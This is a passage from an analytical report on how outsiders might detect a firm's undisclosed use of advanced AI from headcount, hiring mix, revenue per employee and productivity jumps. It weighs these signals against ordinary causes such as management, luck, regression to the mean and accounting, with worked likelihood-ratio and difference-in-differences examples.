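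The example assumes that twice the hours give twice the quality. With diminishing returns, the gains would be smaller. The model also doesn't suit jobs made up of separate tasks. If a clerk processes 50 unrelated forms a day and AI takes half of them, the firm can process the same number of forms with half the clerks. Gans and Goldfarb claim that the usual indices of AI exposure, which add up the risk task by task, overstate job losses where tasks depend on one another.

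Steady improvement in AI can also cause sudden changes in a firm. In the example, the firm changes nothing as the AI's coding improves from 0.2 to 0.4, then hands over the whole task at 0.42. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) reaches a similar result from the order in which people do their tasks. A firm gains more from automating one step if AI can also do the steps next to it, so much of the gain arrives only once AI is reliable enough to handle a whole chain. An abrupt fall in hiring might therefore follow from a slightly better version of a public model, without a secret leap in the firm's AI.

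### Which staff the firm hires

A company's mix of staff can change while its headcount stays the same. Toner and colleagues give the example of a developer that lays off entry-level research engineers and hires research scientists instead. Engineers mostly write code, monitor experiments and fix bugs, while scientists choose hypotheses and interpret unexpected results. Such a change could mean the company expects to automate the engineers' work soon but not the scientists'.

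To see such a change, an outsider has to count the relevant staff. Chan and colleagues recommend counting AI researchers by team and seniority, and leaving out staff who build products on top of existing models or work in sales, marketing or law. Suppose a firm has 200 researchers both before and after it adopts advanced AI, but the number of juniors among them falls from 100 to 60. If 30% of firms with undisclosed advanced AI use show such a shift and 10% of other firms do, the likelihood ratio is 3. Seeing the shift would then raise a 5% probability of undisclosed use to about 14%, but an outsider who looked only at the total would miss it.

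The 10% is a guess and could easily be too low. A firm that can't spare anyone to train beginners will also prefer experienced staff, as will one that has just raised enough money to poach them. And a firm can replace junior coders with an AI tool it bought openly.

Pay is harder to interpret. Chan and colleagues suggest that a widening performance gap between the best researchers and the rest could be a sign of powerful AI tools, if some people use them much better than others. They propose salaries or individual compute budgets as rough measures of performance. But *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2026) finds that in many of the cases it models, better automation first narrows inequality between workers and then widens it. A narrowing pay gap could therefore also be a sign of advanced AI.

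Rising pay doesn't necessarily mean that staff have become more productive. *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) models people who find their work less meaningful once a machine can do it, and whose employers may have to pay them more to compensate. Changes in how people work may also not show up in the total wage bill. In another model, from *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, Gans shows that two jobs with the same automated tasks and the same payroll cost can still differ in the hours people work and how they spend them.

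### Hiring at Anthropic and OpenAI

Three sources give Anthropic's headcount at different dates. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* gives the 2023 figures, and *Anthropic Aktie*, from the German investor site aktiencheck.de, gives the figure for the end of 2024. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports the latest figure from the company's amended IPO filing. It also reports that headcount grew by about 170% in the year to September 2026, which implies about 1,960 employees in September 2025.

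| Date | Anthropic employees | Growth since the previous date, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | 85 | – |
| Late 2023 | 300 | at least 3.5-fold |
| End of 2024 | about 940 | about 3-fold |
| September 2025 | about 1,960 | 2.7-fold |
| September 2026 | about 5,300 | 2.7-fold |

Anthropic's headcount grew at the same rate before and after October 2025, the starting point for METR's measurement of the acceleration in its research, so anyone waiting for a hiring slowdown would have missed the speed-up. Anthropic might have hired even more people without AI, and the figures don't separate researchers from the sales staff its fast-growing business needed. But outsiders usually face these same uncertainties when they interpret a firm's headcount.

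Drawing on the same filing, Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that internal Claude use, valued at the prices customers pay, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. In April that value overtook the company's monthly spending on staff, excluding pay in shares. Customer prices are far above what it costs Anthropic to run the model, so this doesn't mean the company spent more on AI than on staff. If internal use costs Anthropic the same 15 cents or so per dollar of list price as serving customers does, then in April it cost roughly 15% of the wage bill.

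In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI also planned to grow, from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of the year (Tetley, 2026). The report relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not immediately verify it (The Indian Express, *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*). The reporting is evidence of a plan and doesn't show how many people OpenAI went on to hire.

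OpenAI planned for most of the new staff to work in product development, engineering, research and sales, and for some to be specialists who help other companies use its tools (The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026*). Helping customers is a good reason to hire even if AI is taking over research, but the plan also included researchers and engineers. FirstIn, a company that tracks job boards, listed 749 open positions at OpenAI on 21 August (*OpenAI hiring trends*).

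Both companies kept recruiting while they used AI heavily, so continued hiring is very little evidence against undisclosed advanced use at a frontier developer. It would be much more surprising if one of them stopped hiring researchers while its compute and results kept growing. The bottleneck model predicts this pattern in the last stage of automation, so a forecaster who saw it should urgently look for other evidence.

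### Revenue per employee

Investors often divide a firm's revenue by its number of employees to judge how productive it is. The ratio should rise if AI replaces staff, but it also depends a lot on how it is calculated.

Anthropic is a good example because its revenue and headcount both changed fast. Its revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 13 times as much as in the same months of 2025. About $2 billion of the 2025 revenue must have come in the last quarter, so revenue for the twelve months to September 2026 was roughly $35.3 billion. Dividing that by the 5,300 employees at the end of September gives $6.7 million per employee, in line with the "more than $6.6 million" in the filing.

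Most of those people had joined during the year, though. Using the average of the opening and closing headcounts, about 3,630, gives $9.7 million. Multiplying the third quarter's revenue of $16.96 billion by four and dividing by the closing headcount gives $12.8 million. All three calculations are reasonable, so comparisons between firms or years are meaningful only if they use the same one throughout.

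Revenue per employee was $1.4 million a year earlier, calculated by the filing's method. Anthropic credits part of the increase to its staff's use of Claude, but a sales boom explains much of it. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before. Customers pay by usage, so when they use the models more, Anthropic needs many more chips but not nine times as many employees.

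Revenue per employee also depends on accounting. Anthropic counts its payments to cloud partners as a cost. A firm that subtracted them from revenue instead would report less revenue per employee for the same business. According to *Anthropic Aktie*, industry reports put Meta at about $3.2 million per employee and Google at about $2.5 million, but both companies sell mostly advertising, so comparing their figures with Anthropic's gives little evidence of who uses more AI.

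Ordinary firms have the same problem on a smaller scale. One example is a hypothetical software company with 1,000 employees and $300 million in annual revenue.

| What changes | Revenue | Employees | Revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $300 million | 1,000 | $300,000 |
| AI replaces 100 employees | $300 million | 900 | $333,000 |
| The firm raises prices by 10% and keeps its customers | $330 million | 1,000 | $330,000 |
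| A contractor takes over the work of 150 support staff | $300 million | 850 | $353,000 |
| Sales grow by 25% with no new staff | $375 million | 1,000 | $375,000 |

Replacing a tenth of the workforce with AI raises revenue per employee about as much as a 10% price rise does, and less than outsourcing customer support does. An outsider can remove the effect of prices by dividing units sold by the number of employees, and much of the effect of outsourcing by subtracting payments to contractors from revenue. A sales boom in software is harder to correct for, because selling another copy takes almost no labour with or without AI.

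### Young workers in exposed jobs

Commercially available AI may already have changed the labour market in which every firm recruits. The best-known evidence comes from Stanford's "Canaries" research. In their August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers in general.

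If AI caused the gap, the bottleneck model could explain why it hit the young. Beginners often get the well-defined tasks that AI can already do, while their senior colleagues do the work that is still a bottleneck. But Lambert and Schindler have proposed remote work as another explanation. A firm whose experienced staff work from home may find beginners harder to train. The two explanations are hard to separate because computer work is both exposed to AI and easy to do from home. Comparing AI-exposed jobs done on site with those done remotely would help. If AI is responsible, young workers should be losing ground in both.

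Which explanation is right matters less when judging a single firm, because either one makes it more common for firms without secret AI to employ few young people. That raises the denominator of the likelihood ratio. If the number of junior analysts at a bank has fallen by a fifth relative to its other staff, the bank may look much like its competitors. A forecaster should begin to suspect secret AI only if the fall is much larger than at those competitors, or came well before theirs.

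### Ordinary reasons for cutting jobs

Firms froze hiring and cut jobs long before AI could do any of the work. Several of the usual causes were also present in the years when AI spread.

The US Federal Reserve raised interest rates steeply in 2022 and 2023, which made it more expensive to pay staff now for products that would earn money later. Many technology firms had also overhired during the pandemic. Others moved jobs to cheaper countries, or cut costs to show better profits before selling shares.

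Tax rules can have a large effect on hiring. From 2022, US firms had to spread the deduction for domestic research costs, including software developers' salaries, over five years instead of taking it at once, and they could deduct only 10% in the first year. A start-up that earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers therefore had a taxable profit of $900,000 and owed $189,000 in federal tax. A law passed in July 2025 restored the immediate deduction for research done in the United States. The old rule might help explain why a firm cut developers in 2023, but it is a poor explanation for a hiring freeze that began in 2026.

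Each cause should leave different traces.

| Cause | Who is most affected | What else an outsider might see |
|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | New recruits in most departments | Similar freezes at rivals that depend on borrowing or outside investment |
| Earlier overhiring | The departments that had grown fastest | Headcount returning to its older trend |
| Offshoring | Staff whose work can be done remotely | Advertisements for the same jobs in other countries |
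| The 2022 tax rule | US developers, especially at firms with little profit | Cuts soon after the first large tax bills |
| A coming share sale | Support staff and unprofitable projects | A filing for the sale, and cuts to other spending |
| AI | People whose tasks AI can do | The same department producing as much or more, without new contractors |

The last row is the most useful test, but the hardest to carry out from outside. A firm that halves its support team and still answers customers as quickly as before has found another way to do the work, whereas a firm whose customers now wait twice as long has only saved money.

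A hiring freeze is also weaker evidence of undisclosed advanced AI use in years when other causes of freezes are more common. Suppose that in a normal year 30% of firms with such use freeze hiring, as do 15% of other firms. A freeze then has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the probability of such use from 5% to 9.5%. When interest rates rise, the figures might be 60% and 50%, and a freeze would raise the probability from 5% to only 5.9%.

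### When firms blame AI

Sometimes a firm gives the reason for its job cuts. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 1.2 million job cuts announced by US employers in 2025. Employers gave AI as the reason for about 55,000 of them, or less than 5%. By March 2026, more companies were laying people off or pausing hiring, often citing AI, according to Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026).

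These explanations are not very reliable. "AI now does this work" sounds better than "we hired too many people" or "sales are down", and it may please shareholders. Blaming AI for cuts made for other reasons is a form of AI washing, which means exaggerating a firm's use of AI or its effects.

The reasons firms give for job cuts can be misleading. Suppose 1,000 firms cut jobs, AI is the main reason at 100 of them, and 60 of those say so. If 10% of the other 900 firms also blame AI, then 150 firms blame AI, but only 60 of them (40%) do so truthfully. The 850 firms that give another reason would still include 40 that cut jobs mainly because of AI.

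Secrecy has the opposite effect, since a firm that wants to hide what its AI can do has reason to describe its cuts as a reorganisation. The two distortions tend to affect different firms and don't reliably cancel out. If a firm truthfully announces that it has replaced 500 people with AI, it has disclosed that use. The announcement is evidence about AI and jobs, but weak evidence of *undisclosed* advanced use unless the cuts go well beyond what the AI the firm describes could do.

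An outsider can test a firm's claim that AI led to its job cuts by asking what AI the firm had when it decided on the cuts, and whether that AI could do those particular jobs. If the firm advertises the same jobs a few months later, or hires a contractor to do them, the claim was probably mistaken or misleading.

Anthropic has a different reason to talk about how few people it needs. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* interprets the company's figures on code and revenue per employee as part of Anthropic's effort to present itself to investors as a model of productivity. Securities law gives a company strong reasons to report its headcount and revenue accurately. But it is a matter of judgement how much Claude contributes to revenue per employee, and Anthropic benefits from a high estimate.

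### Where the figures come from

Job advertisements usually give the earliest warning, because a firm stops advertising before its headcount falls. They also list job titles and locations, which help to reveal offshoring or a shift towards senior staff. But one advertisement can stand for several jobs or for none. On FirstIn's list, OpenAI's advertisement for a robustness and safety researcher had been open for 3.2 years, and 55 other positions were counted together as "filled or pulled", so the list doesn't show how many of them led to hires. A forecaster should count new advertisements each month, by type of job, instead of the total open.

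Chan and colleagues note that outsiders can gather headcounts and hiring trends from public sources such as LinkedIn. Professional profiles are the best public source on the makeup of a firm's workforce, since they show who joined, who left and what they did before. But people may take months to record that they have left a job, and job titles mean different things at different firms. At a secretive trading house, many employees may have no profile, or one that doesn't describe their work.

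Large layoffs in the United States can leave a more formal record. Federal law generally requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff, and many states publish the notices. Since 2025, New York's form has included a question about whether automation contributed. The notices give reliable dates and numbers for the cuts they cover, but they leave out hiring freezes, small rounds of dismissals and people who leave without being replaced, so the firm with 100 junior engineers could lose half of them in two years without filing a notice.

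Company filings give the most dependable headcounts, but they usually arrive late and seldom break staff down by the kind of work they do. A listed US company normally reports its headcount once a year. Private US companies usually don't report theirs, so the public had no official headcount for Anthropic until it prepared to sell shares. In Britain, many private companies have to state their average number of employees in their annual accounts, so an outsider can find at least one figure for a trading house there, though it may be more than a year old when it is published.

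## Excluding good management, luck and other ordinary causes

A firm that speeds up its research, keeps a product off the market and hires few people may simply be better run or luckier than its rivals. A forecaster needs to know how often ordinary firms show the same signs, because that frequency is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Economists have measured the differences between ordinary firms for decades and found them to be very large.

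### How much firms differ without secret technology

Economists usually compare firms by total factor productivity, which is output divided by a weighted combination of measured inputs, such as staff, equipment and materials. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) reviews their findings. In a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, the factory at the 90th percentile made 1.92 times as much as the factory at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. In China and India the ratio was above five.

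The American figure comes from 1977 data, so AI did not cause it. Output per worker varied even more than total factor productivity, by a factor of about four, according to Conversable Economist's *The Dispersion of High- and Low-Productivity Firms Within an Industry* (2019). The same article reports that a computer firm at the 75th percentile is 400% more productive than one at the 25th. It is therefore not unusual for a software company to produce several times as much per employee as its competitor.

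A sudden change in productivity is more informative than a high level, because productivity differences between factories last. Syverson reports that a factory's productivity in one year predicts its productivity in the next with a coefficient of 0.6 to 0.8. For a rough estimate of how often large jumps occur, assume that the logarithm of productivity is normally distributed with the spread seen in American factories, and that the correlation between consecutive years is 0.7. Then about 18% of factories gain at least 20% on their industry in any given year, about 2% gain at least 50%, and roughly one in 5,000 doubles its productivity relative to the industry.

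Real data probably contain more extreme cases than a normal distribution does, and research output is more erratic than factory output. Even so, a gain of about a fifth, which modest AI use might produce, is common without AI, while a doubling needs a special explanation.

### What management can explain

Good management is the most obvious rival explanation. In *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (2007), Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen measured it at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Their interviewers telephoned plant managers and scored each firm on 18 practices, such as setting targets and promoting people. They asked open questions, did not tell the managers they were being scored, and did not discuss the firm's financial results. When different interviewers called the same firm, their scores had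 a correlation of 0.73.

Syverson reports that firms at the 75th percentile for management were 3.2% to 7.5% more productive than firms at the 25th. That is only 10% to 23% of the gap between firms at the 75th and 25th percentiles of productivity. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen later studied more countries and attributed about 30% of productivity differences to management.

Surveys like these can't easily show that good management *causes* high productivity, since successful firms may be able to afford better managers. A randomised trial can. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, in *Does Management Matter?* (2013), gave free advice from an international consulting firm to randomly chosen Indian textile plants and compared them with plants that did not get it. The trial began in 2008 with 17 large firms around Mumbai, according to J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services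 in India*. Many of the factories were dirty and disorganised, and on average 19% of their workers did nothing but check cloth and mend defects. The consultants first diagnosed each plant's problems and then spent four months helping to fix them. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year, and within three years the firms that got the advice had opened more plants. (An earlier working paper, also called *Does Management Matter?*, put the gain at 11%.)

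The trial was small, and weaving cloth is not much like research. The plants were also poorly run at the start, so a well-run company would probably gain less from the same advice. Even so, the 17% gain is a useful benchmark. Attributing a doubling of output within a year to better management means claiming an effect about six times as large.

In the worked example of a firm whose output doubles, exceptional management had a 30% chance of causing the doubling by itself, which now looks too high. Cutting it to 5% would raise the final probability of advanced AI from 30% to 52%. But AI rarely doubles a firm's output either. If AI's chance of doing so by itself is 10% instead of 60%, about 12.7% of firms with advanced AI will double their output for any reason, compared with 3% of other firms. With both changes, the final probability is 18%.

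Some management changes work faster than others. Syverson describes research on production lines in which practices such as teamwork, cross-training and performance pay did little separately but much more together. A firm that introduces them all at once may therefore improve abruptly. Individual bosses also matter, though only moderately. Bertrand and Schoar followed top executives who moved between American companies. The company and the year explained 72% of the variation in return on assets (profit as a share of what a company owns), and accounting for which executives were in charge raised this to 77%.

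An outsider who wants to credit management for a good year needs evidence independent of that year's results. *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance* (Rosenzweig, 2007) calls the mistake of inferring good management from good results the halo effect. In February 2005, *Fortune* ranked Dell first among the world's most admired companies. Two years later, after its results had slumped, commentators described it as complacent and hubristic. Press profiles written after a success are therefore nearly worthless as evidence of good management. Bloom and Van Reenen avoided this problem by choosing firms small enough that interviewers would not already know how well they were performing.

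### How often luck produces a winning streak

If 2,000 firms each have an independent 10% chance every year of finishing in the top tenth, a given firm has a one-in-a-thousand chance (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) of doing so three years running. About two of the firms will therefore do it by luck alone in any three-year period. Over a decade, about 15 will have such a streak at some point, and each could give a convincing account of how it earned its success.

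In reality the years are not independent. Michael Raynor, Mumtaz Ahmed and Andrew Henderson studied the return on assets of every company listed on American exchanges from 1966 to 2006. After adjusting for industry, size and other factors, they found that a firm in the top tenth stayed there the next year 49% of the time (*Where Have You Gone Joe DiMaggio*, Ivey Business Journal). At that rate, about 48 of the 2,000 firms, rather than two, would have three top years in a row. Some of those 48 probably have a real and lasting advantage that doesn't require secret technology, such as a patent or a famous brand.

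The three researchers then tested the companies that 11 popular studies of business success had presented as models. They simulated the whole period 1,000 times, with each firm moving between tenths at the observed rates, and checked whether each firm's actual record was too good to be an ordinary result of those movements. Only 30 of the 228 companies passed their strictest test. None of the 11 model companies in *Good to Great*, one of the best-known of these books, passed. A later, larger search, which Raynor describes in Deloitte's *You should be so lucky*, found that fewer than 350 of more than 25,000 companies stood out.

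Failing the test does not show that a firm was merely lucky. A firm with a real but common kind of advantage can also fail, because the simulation treats ordinary persistence as part of the background. Passing also takes a very long record, and a firm with ten years of data had to be in the top tenth in all ten. By then anyone's secret AI would be obsolete, so a forecaster needs evidence other than a long run of good years.

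### Regression to the mean and the firm that stood out

An extreme result usually combines a real advantage with good luck, and the luck seldom repeats, so the next result tends to be closer to average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. In the data on American companies, where the tenths are numbered from 0 (bottom) to 9 (top), firms in the top tenth averaged 7.4 the following year and firms in the bottom tenth averaged 1.6.

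Regression to the mean can mislead a forecaster. A firm that attracts attention with an exceptionally good year will probably do less well the next, and a forecaster who believes it has secret AI may read the decline as a sign that it has begun to hide its results. Firms also tend to recover after a terrible year, and if a firm announced a new AI strategy at the low point, people will credit the strategy for the recovery.

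Selection also affects how much a striking result should change anyone's mind. In this invented example, 1% of 2,000 firms have undisclosed advanced AI, and a certain jump in output appears in 60% of those firms and 5% of the others. A forecaster who screens all 2,000 will find 12 true cases and 99 false ones, so a firm picked from the list has only an 11% chance of having such AI. If a former employee's tip had instead justified a prior probability of 20% for one firm before the screening, the same jump, with the same likelihood ratio of 12, would raise the probability to 75%. It is a mistake to treat a firm found by screening as if there had been an independent reason to suspect it.

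Searching many *measures* is worse because it weakens the signal itself. A forecaster who examines ten unrelated measures, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 40% chance of finding at least one jump at an ordinary firm. Even if every firm with secret AI showed a jump somewhere, finding one would have a likelihood ratio of at most 2.5. Forecasters can avoid this problem by choosing the measure before they look at the data.

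### Skill, luck and risk in trading

Investment funds are the best-studied case of luck that looks like skill, and the findings apply directly to a trading house with suspiciously good profits. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, examined 3,156 American share funds between 1984 and 2006. They estimated each fund's alpha, which is its average return beyond that of a comparable passive portfolio. They then subtracted each fund's alpha from its returns, so that the returns still varied realistically but had no average advantage over the passive portfolio. Finally, they ran 10,000 simulations, each drawing months at random from these adjusted returns, to see what records chance would produce.

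Fama and French judged each record by its t-statistic, the estimated alpha divided by its standard error. After costs, the real fund at the 95th percentile scored 1.54, while the corresponding simulated fund averaged 1.68, which means few managers were good enough to cover their costs. Before costs, the real fund scored 2.04, so some managers had a little skill. Fama and French estimated that only about 2.3% of funds had a true edge of more than 2.5% a year.

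Other researchers are less pessimistic. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, show that Fama and French's test often misses skilled funds, particularly because of how it handles funds with short histories. Harvey and Liu's corrected versions of the test give results between Fama and French's and those of an earlier, more favourable study. *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* (2015) measures skill by the money a fund extracts from the market instead of its percentage return, and reports large differences in skill that persist for up to ten years.

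The dispute over ruling out luck is about small advantages, which take a long time to detect. If a fund's yearly return varies around its benchmark with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, an edge of 1.25 points a year takes 64 years to reach a t-statistic of 2, while an edge of 10 points takes only one year. A trading house whose secret model gave it a slight advantage could therefore go unnoticed for decades.

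A firm can also make a huge profit by taking a large risk that happens to succeed. *Luck versus Skill*, by Cochrane and Moskowitz, notes that a fund can raise its apparent returns without any skill by borrowing money or buying riskier shares. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) explains James March's 1991 finding that when enough firms compete, the winner is likely to be the one with the most variable results, whatever its average.

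Imagine 1,000 cautious traders whose returns average 10% a year with a standard deviation of 5 points, and 1,000 reckless ones who average 5% with a standard deviation of 20 points. About 23 cautious traders and 227 reckless ones will earn more than 20% in a year. The 12 or so who earn more than 50% will all be reckless, even though reckless traders earn less on average. About 400 reckless traders will lose money, compared with 23 cautious ones, so an outsider should look at a firm's bad months as closely as its good ones. High profits fit a better forecasting model when losses are few, since gambling would usually bring heavy losses as well.

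*Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (Denrell and Liu, 2012) adds a mechanism that works even when nobody takes unusual risks. In its model, as Liu and Tsay describe it, success brings further success, much more strongly for some competitors than for others. The very best results are then a sign that early luck was strongly reinforced, and the competitors just below the top have more ability on average. Among 8,297 acts on the American music charts, those that reached the top 20 placed their next single between 40 and 45 on average, while those that reached places 22 to 30 did better with their next single.

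An AI developer with one lucky release attracts customers, investors and recruits, who help it succeed again. Its research may then accelerate for years without any secret model.

Luck can also make a business decision look inspired. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) shows that someone who correctly predicts an extreme event may be a poor forecaster, because people who make wild predictions are the most likely to get one right. If a firm bought a large stock of chips just before a shortage, an outsider should check how its other bold bets turned out before inferring that an AI had predicted the shortage.

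### More inputs, purchased output and borrowed methods

A firm may also produce more because it is using more. Syverson calls measured productivity a residual, whatever growth in output remains once the measured inputs have been accounted for. Anything the analyst fails to measure ends up in it. The same arithmetic works for a research firm with two inputs, compute and staff:

unexplained growth = growth in output ÷ (growth in compute^*a* × growth in staff^*b*)

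Here each growth figure is a ratio to the previous year, and *a* and *b* are weights that add up to 1. Under standard assumptions, each weight is that input's share of total costs. If a firm's output rises by 60% while its compute doubles and its staff grows by 20%, equal weights predict growth of 55%, so output is only 3% higher than the growth in compute and staff explains. With weights of 0.3 for compute and 0.7 for staff, it is 14% higher.

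If the suspected cause is a secret AI model, part of the extra compute may be running that model. Dividing by *all* the compute would then remove the effect that the forecaster is looking for, so only chips used for ordinary experiments and training should count as an input.

Recruited talent is another unmeasured input. A head count gives equal weight to a leading researcher and a new graduate, so a firm that poaches a strong team seems to become suddenly more productive. The team's old employer should become less productive, which outsiders can check.

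If a company that publishes 100 results a year buys one that publishes 40, its total rises by 40% even if nobody works any faster. An analyst can correct for this by comparing the merged firm's output with the two firms' combined output before the acquisition. This is harder when a company hires most of another's staff and licenses its technology without buying the company.

Methods spread quickly in AI because researchers publish, change jobs and study each other's products. When one laboratory describes a cheaper way of training models, several others may speed up within months. A firm can also copy a rival's method without announcing it, so evidence that a firm is hiding something does not by itself show that it has advanced AI.

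A change in accounting can raise reported profit without any change in the work. A software company might spend $20 million a year on development and record it all as an immediate cost. If it instead treats one year's spending as an asset and writes it off evenly over five years, it records a cost of only $4 million that year. Its reported profit before tax rises by $16 million, but it has no more cash than before.

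### What each cause predicts

These causes should leave different patterns. The table gives reasonable expectations rather than research findings, and any one firm may be an exception.

| Cause | When output rises | Which departments improve | How long it lasts | Dependence on particular people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better management | Over months, after new managers or practices arrive | Those the new managers run | As long as the practices do | Moderate, mostly on managers |
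| Luck | At no particular time | Usually one project or product | Fades at the next attempt | None, though someone gets the credit |
| Risk-taking | When the gamble pays off | The one that placed the bet | Until a large loss | High, on whoever places the bets |
| More computing power | Soon after new chips start work | Those that run large experiments | While the firm keeps the chips | Low |
| Recruited talent | Some months after the recruits arrive | The recruits' own teams | Until they leave | High |
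| Acquisition | On the day the deal closes | The acquired firm's field | A permanent step up, with no faster growth | Moderate, on the acquired staff |
| Copied methods | After publication or a key hire, often at rivals too | Those that use the method | Permanent, but rivals catch up | Low |
| Accounting change | At the start of a reporting period | None, only the reported figures | Shrinks as later write-offs accumulate | None |
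| Skilled use of public AI | After public models improve | Many that work on computers | Until rivals learn to do the same | Moderate at first, then low |
| Undisclosed advanced use | Often before a comparable public model exists | Many, if access is wide | Until public models catch up | Low |

Two or three columns together can be decisive, though no single one is. If output rises in six departments under different managers, stays high for a year and does not fall when the head of research leaves, then luck, recruitment and a single inspired manager are all poor explanations. More computing power could still explain the rise in the research teams, but not in the legal department.

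If a developer restricted its best model to a small team for security reasons, the gain would appear in that team alone instead of across the firm, and it would look much like the effect of a few brilliant recruits.

### Skilled use of AI that anyone can buy

Skilled use of public AI is the hardest alternative explanation to exclude, because the last two rows of the table differ mainly in timing. A firm that openly uses public models, but more skillfully than others do, may look the same from outside as a firm that hides how widely it uses those models. Only the second counts as undisclosed advanced use, so the forecaster has to start by reading the firm's own statements closely.

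Skilled use of a public model is somewhat easier to distinguish from use of a private one. If a firm's output rises within weeks of a major public release, and again after the next one, it is probably using those models. If output rises well before any public model could do the work, a private model is more likely. However, this test needs frequent data and a long period of private use. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for about six weeks before the company announced it, and quarterly figures could not show whether work sped up during those weeks or just afterwards.

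When a popular AI service fails for several hours, firms that rely on it should produce less code that day. Outsiders can look for this drop by counting the contributions a company's programmers make to public software projects. A drop during each of five or six outages would suggest that the company depends on the public service. Steady output would be weaker evidence that it has a private model, since it may have a second supplier or not use AI for that work.

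Productivity gains at peer firms with the same tools give a rough ceiling on what ordinary causes can explain. If the best of 30 software firms that use the same public models has become 1.4 times as productive, then a firm that has become 1.5 times as productive may just use them slightly better. A fourfold gain is much harder to explain this way. But good management makes both public and private AI more useful, so a forecaster who compares a very well-run firm with average ones will mistake the effects of good management for undisclosed AI.

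### Comparing similar firms around a dated event

Many rival explanations can be dated, such as the arrival of a new research director or the opening of a data centre. The suspected AI use may also have a date, if the forecaster has a report of when the firm finished training a model or gained access to one. The forecaster can then compare the firm with its peers before and after that date, a method economists call difference-in-differences.

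The comparison assumes that, without the event, the firm would have kept pace with the others. Nobody can observe that, but data from before the event can show whether it is plausible. The figures below are invented, with each firm's output set at 100 for the year before the event.

| | Two years before | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected firm | 80 | 100 | 150 |
| Average of similar firms | 95 | 100 | 120 |

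After the event the firm grew by 50% and the others by 20%, so its output was 1.5 ÷ 1.2, or 1.25 times what it would have been had it grown at the others' rate. But the firm was already growing faster the year before, by 25% against about 5% for the others, a ratio of about 1.19. If that lead would have continued anyway, the event accounts for a gain of only about 5% (1.25 ÷ 1.19 ≈ 1.05).

The forecaster should choose comparison firms that resembled the suspected firm before the event, including in recent performance. Firms often replace their managers or adopt new technology after a bad year, when their results would have tended to improve anyway through regression to the mean. This rebound can be mistaken for an effect of the change, and comparing such a firm with others that had an equally bad year removes most of the error. If no single firm is a good match, a weighted average of several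 may closely track the suspected firm's earlier performance.

The method can fail when two events happen close together. If a firm hires a famous research director in March and opens a data centre in April, a rise in output over the summer could be due to either. Comparing teams within the firm helps, because the director and the new chips will probably not affect the same people.

In the Indian trial, researchers chose at random which plants got advice, so better plants were no more likely to get it. This comparison lacks random assignment because firms choose whether to use advanced AI, and the ambitious, rich and well-managed ones are likely to be first.

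### Placebo checks

A placebo check applies the same calculation where the suspected cause cannot be at work, to count how often it gives a false alarm.

Undisclosed AI use is hard to rule out in a present-day firm, so older data give a better baseline for how often performance jumps from ordinary causes. Raynor, Ahmed and Henderson collected data for 1966 to 2006, before today's kind of AI existed. In a given year, about 3% of the companies in the middle two tenths for return on assets jumped to the top tenth. The share was higher, at 4.7%, for companies in the bottom tenth, possibly because firms with terrible results also tend to have volatile ones.

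If 20% of firms with undisclosed advanced AI would make such a jump, the jump has a likelihood ratio of about 7 for a firm that started in the middle and about 4 for one that started at the bottom. A rise from the bottom is therefore weaker evidence than a rise from the middle. These rates apply to profitability, and a forecaster studying research output would need a similar table for that.

With present-day firms, the forecaster can run the comparison on each peer in turn, as if it were the suspect, and see where the real suspect ranks. If the suspect has the largest jump of 20 firms, and all 20 were equally likely to come first by chance, the false-alarm rate is 5%. With only five frontier developers, including the suspect, the false-alarm rate can't be lower than 20%, so coming first has a likelihood ratio of at most 5, however large the jump is. Learning more requires using the size of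 the jump and making assumptions about how such jumps are distributed. If the other four developers are also using private models, their jumps don't show what ordinary causes alone would produce.

Parts of the suspected firm can serve as placebos too. An AI model that writes code and analyses data should do little for a company's canteen or its lorry drivers. If the canteen and drivers improve as much as the programmers do, the likely cause is something that affects the whole company, such as new management. Investigators can also check earlier years, since a firm that doubled its output in 2012 and 2017 was able to do so without advanced AI.

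### What public data can exclude

At a listed company, outsiders can usually exclude acquisitions and accounting changes, because the company must disclose the significant ones. Comparison with similar firms can exclude most industry-wide causes, including published methods that everyone adopts at once, but not a method that one firm quietly copied from another.

Computing power and recruitment fall in between. Company accounts show how much a firm spends on chips but seldom how it uses them, and professional profiles show whom it hired but not how good those people are. An outsider can often show that these inputs grew too slowly to explain the results, as METR did for training compute at Anthropic using internal data. Showing that these inputs grew fast enough is less useful, because a firm with secret AI would also buy chips and hire good people.

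Several separate successes are much less likely to be luck than one, though luck can never be ruled out entirely. If three unrelated projects each had a 10% chance of succeeding, all three would succeed by luck once in a thousand times. The chance is higher when projects share a team, a market or a source of money, because their outcomes are not really separate.

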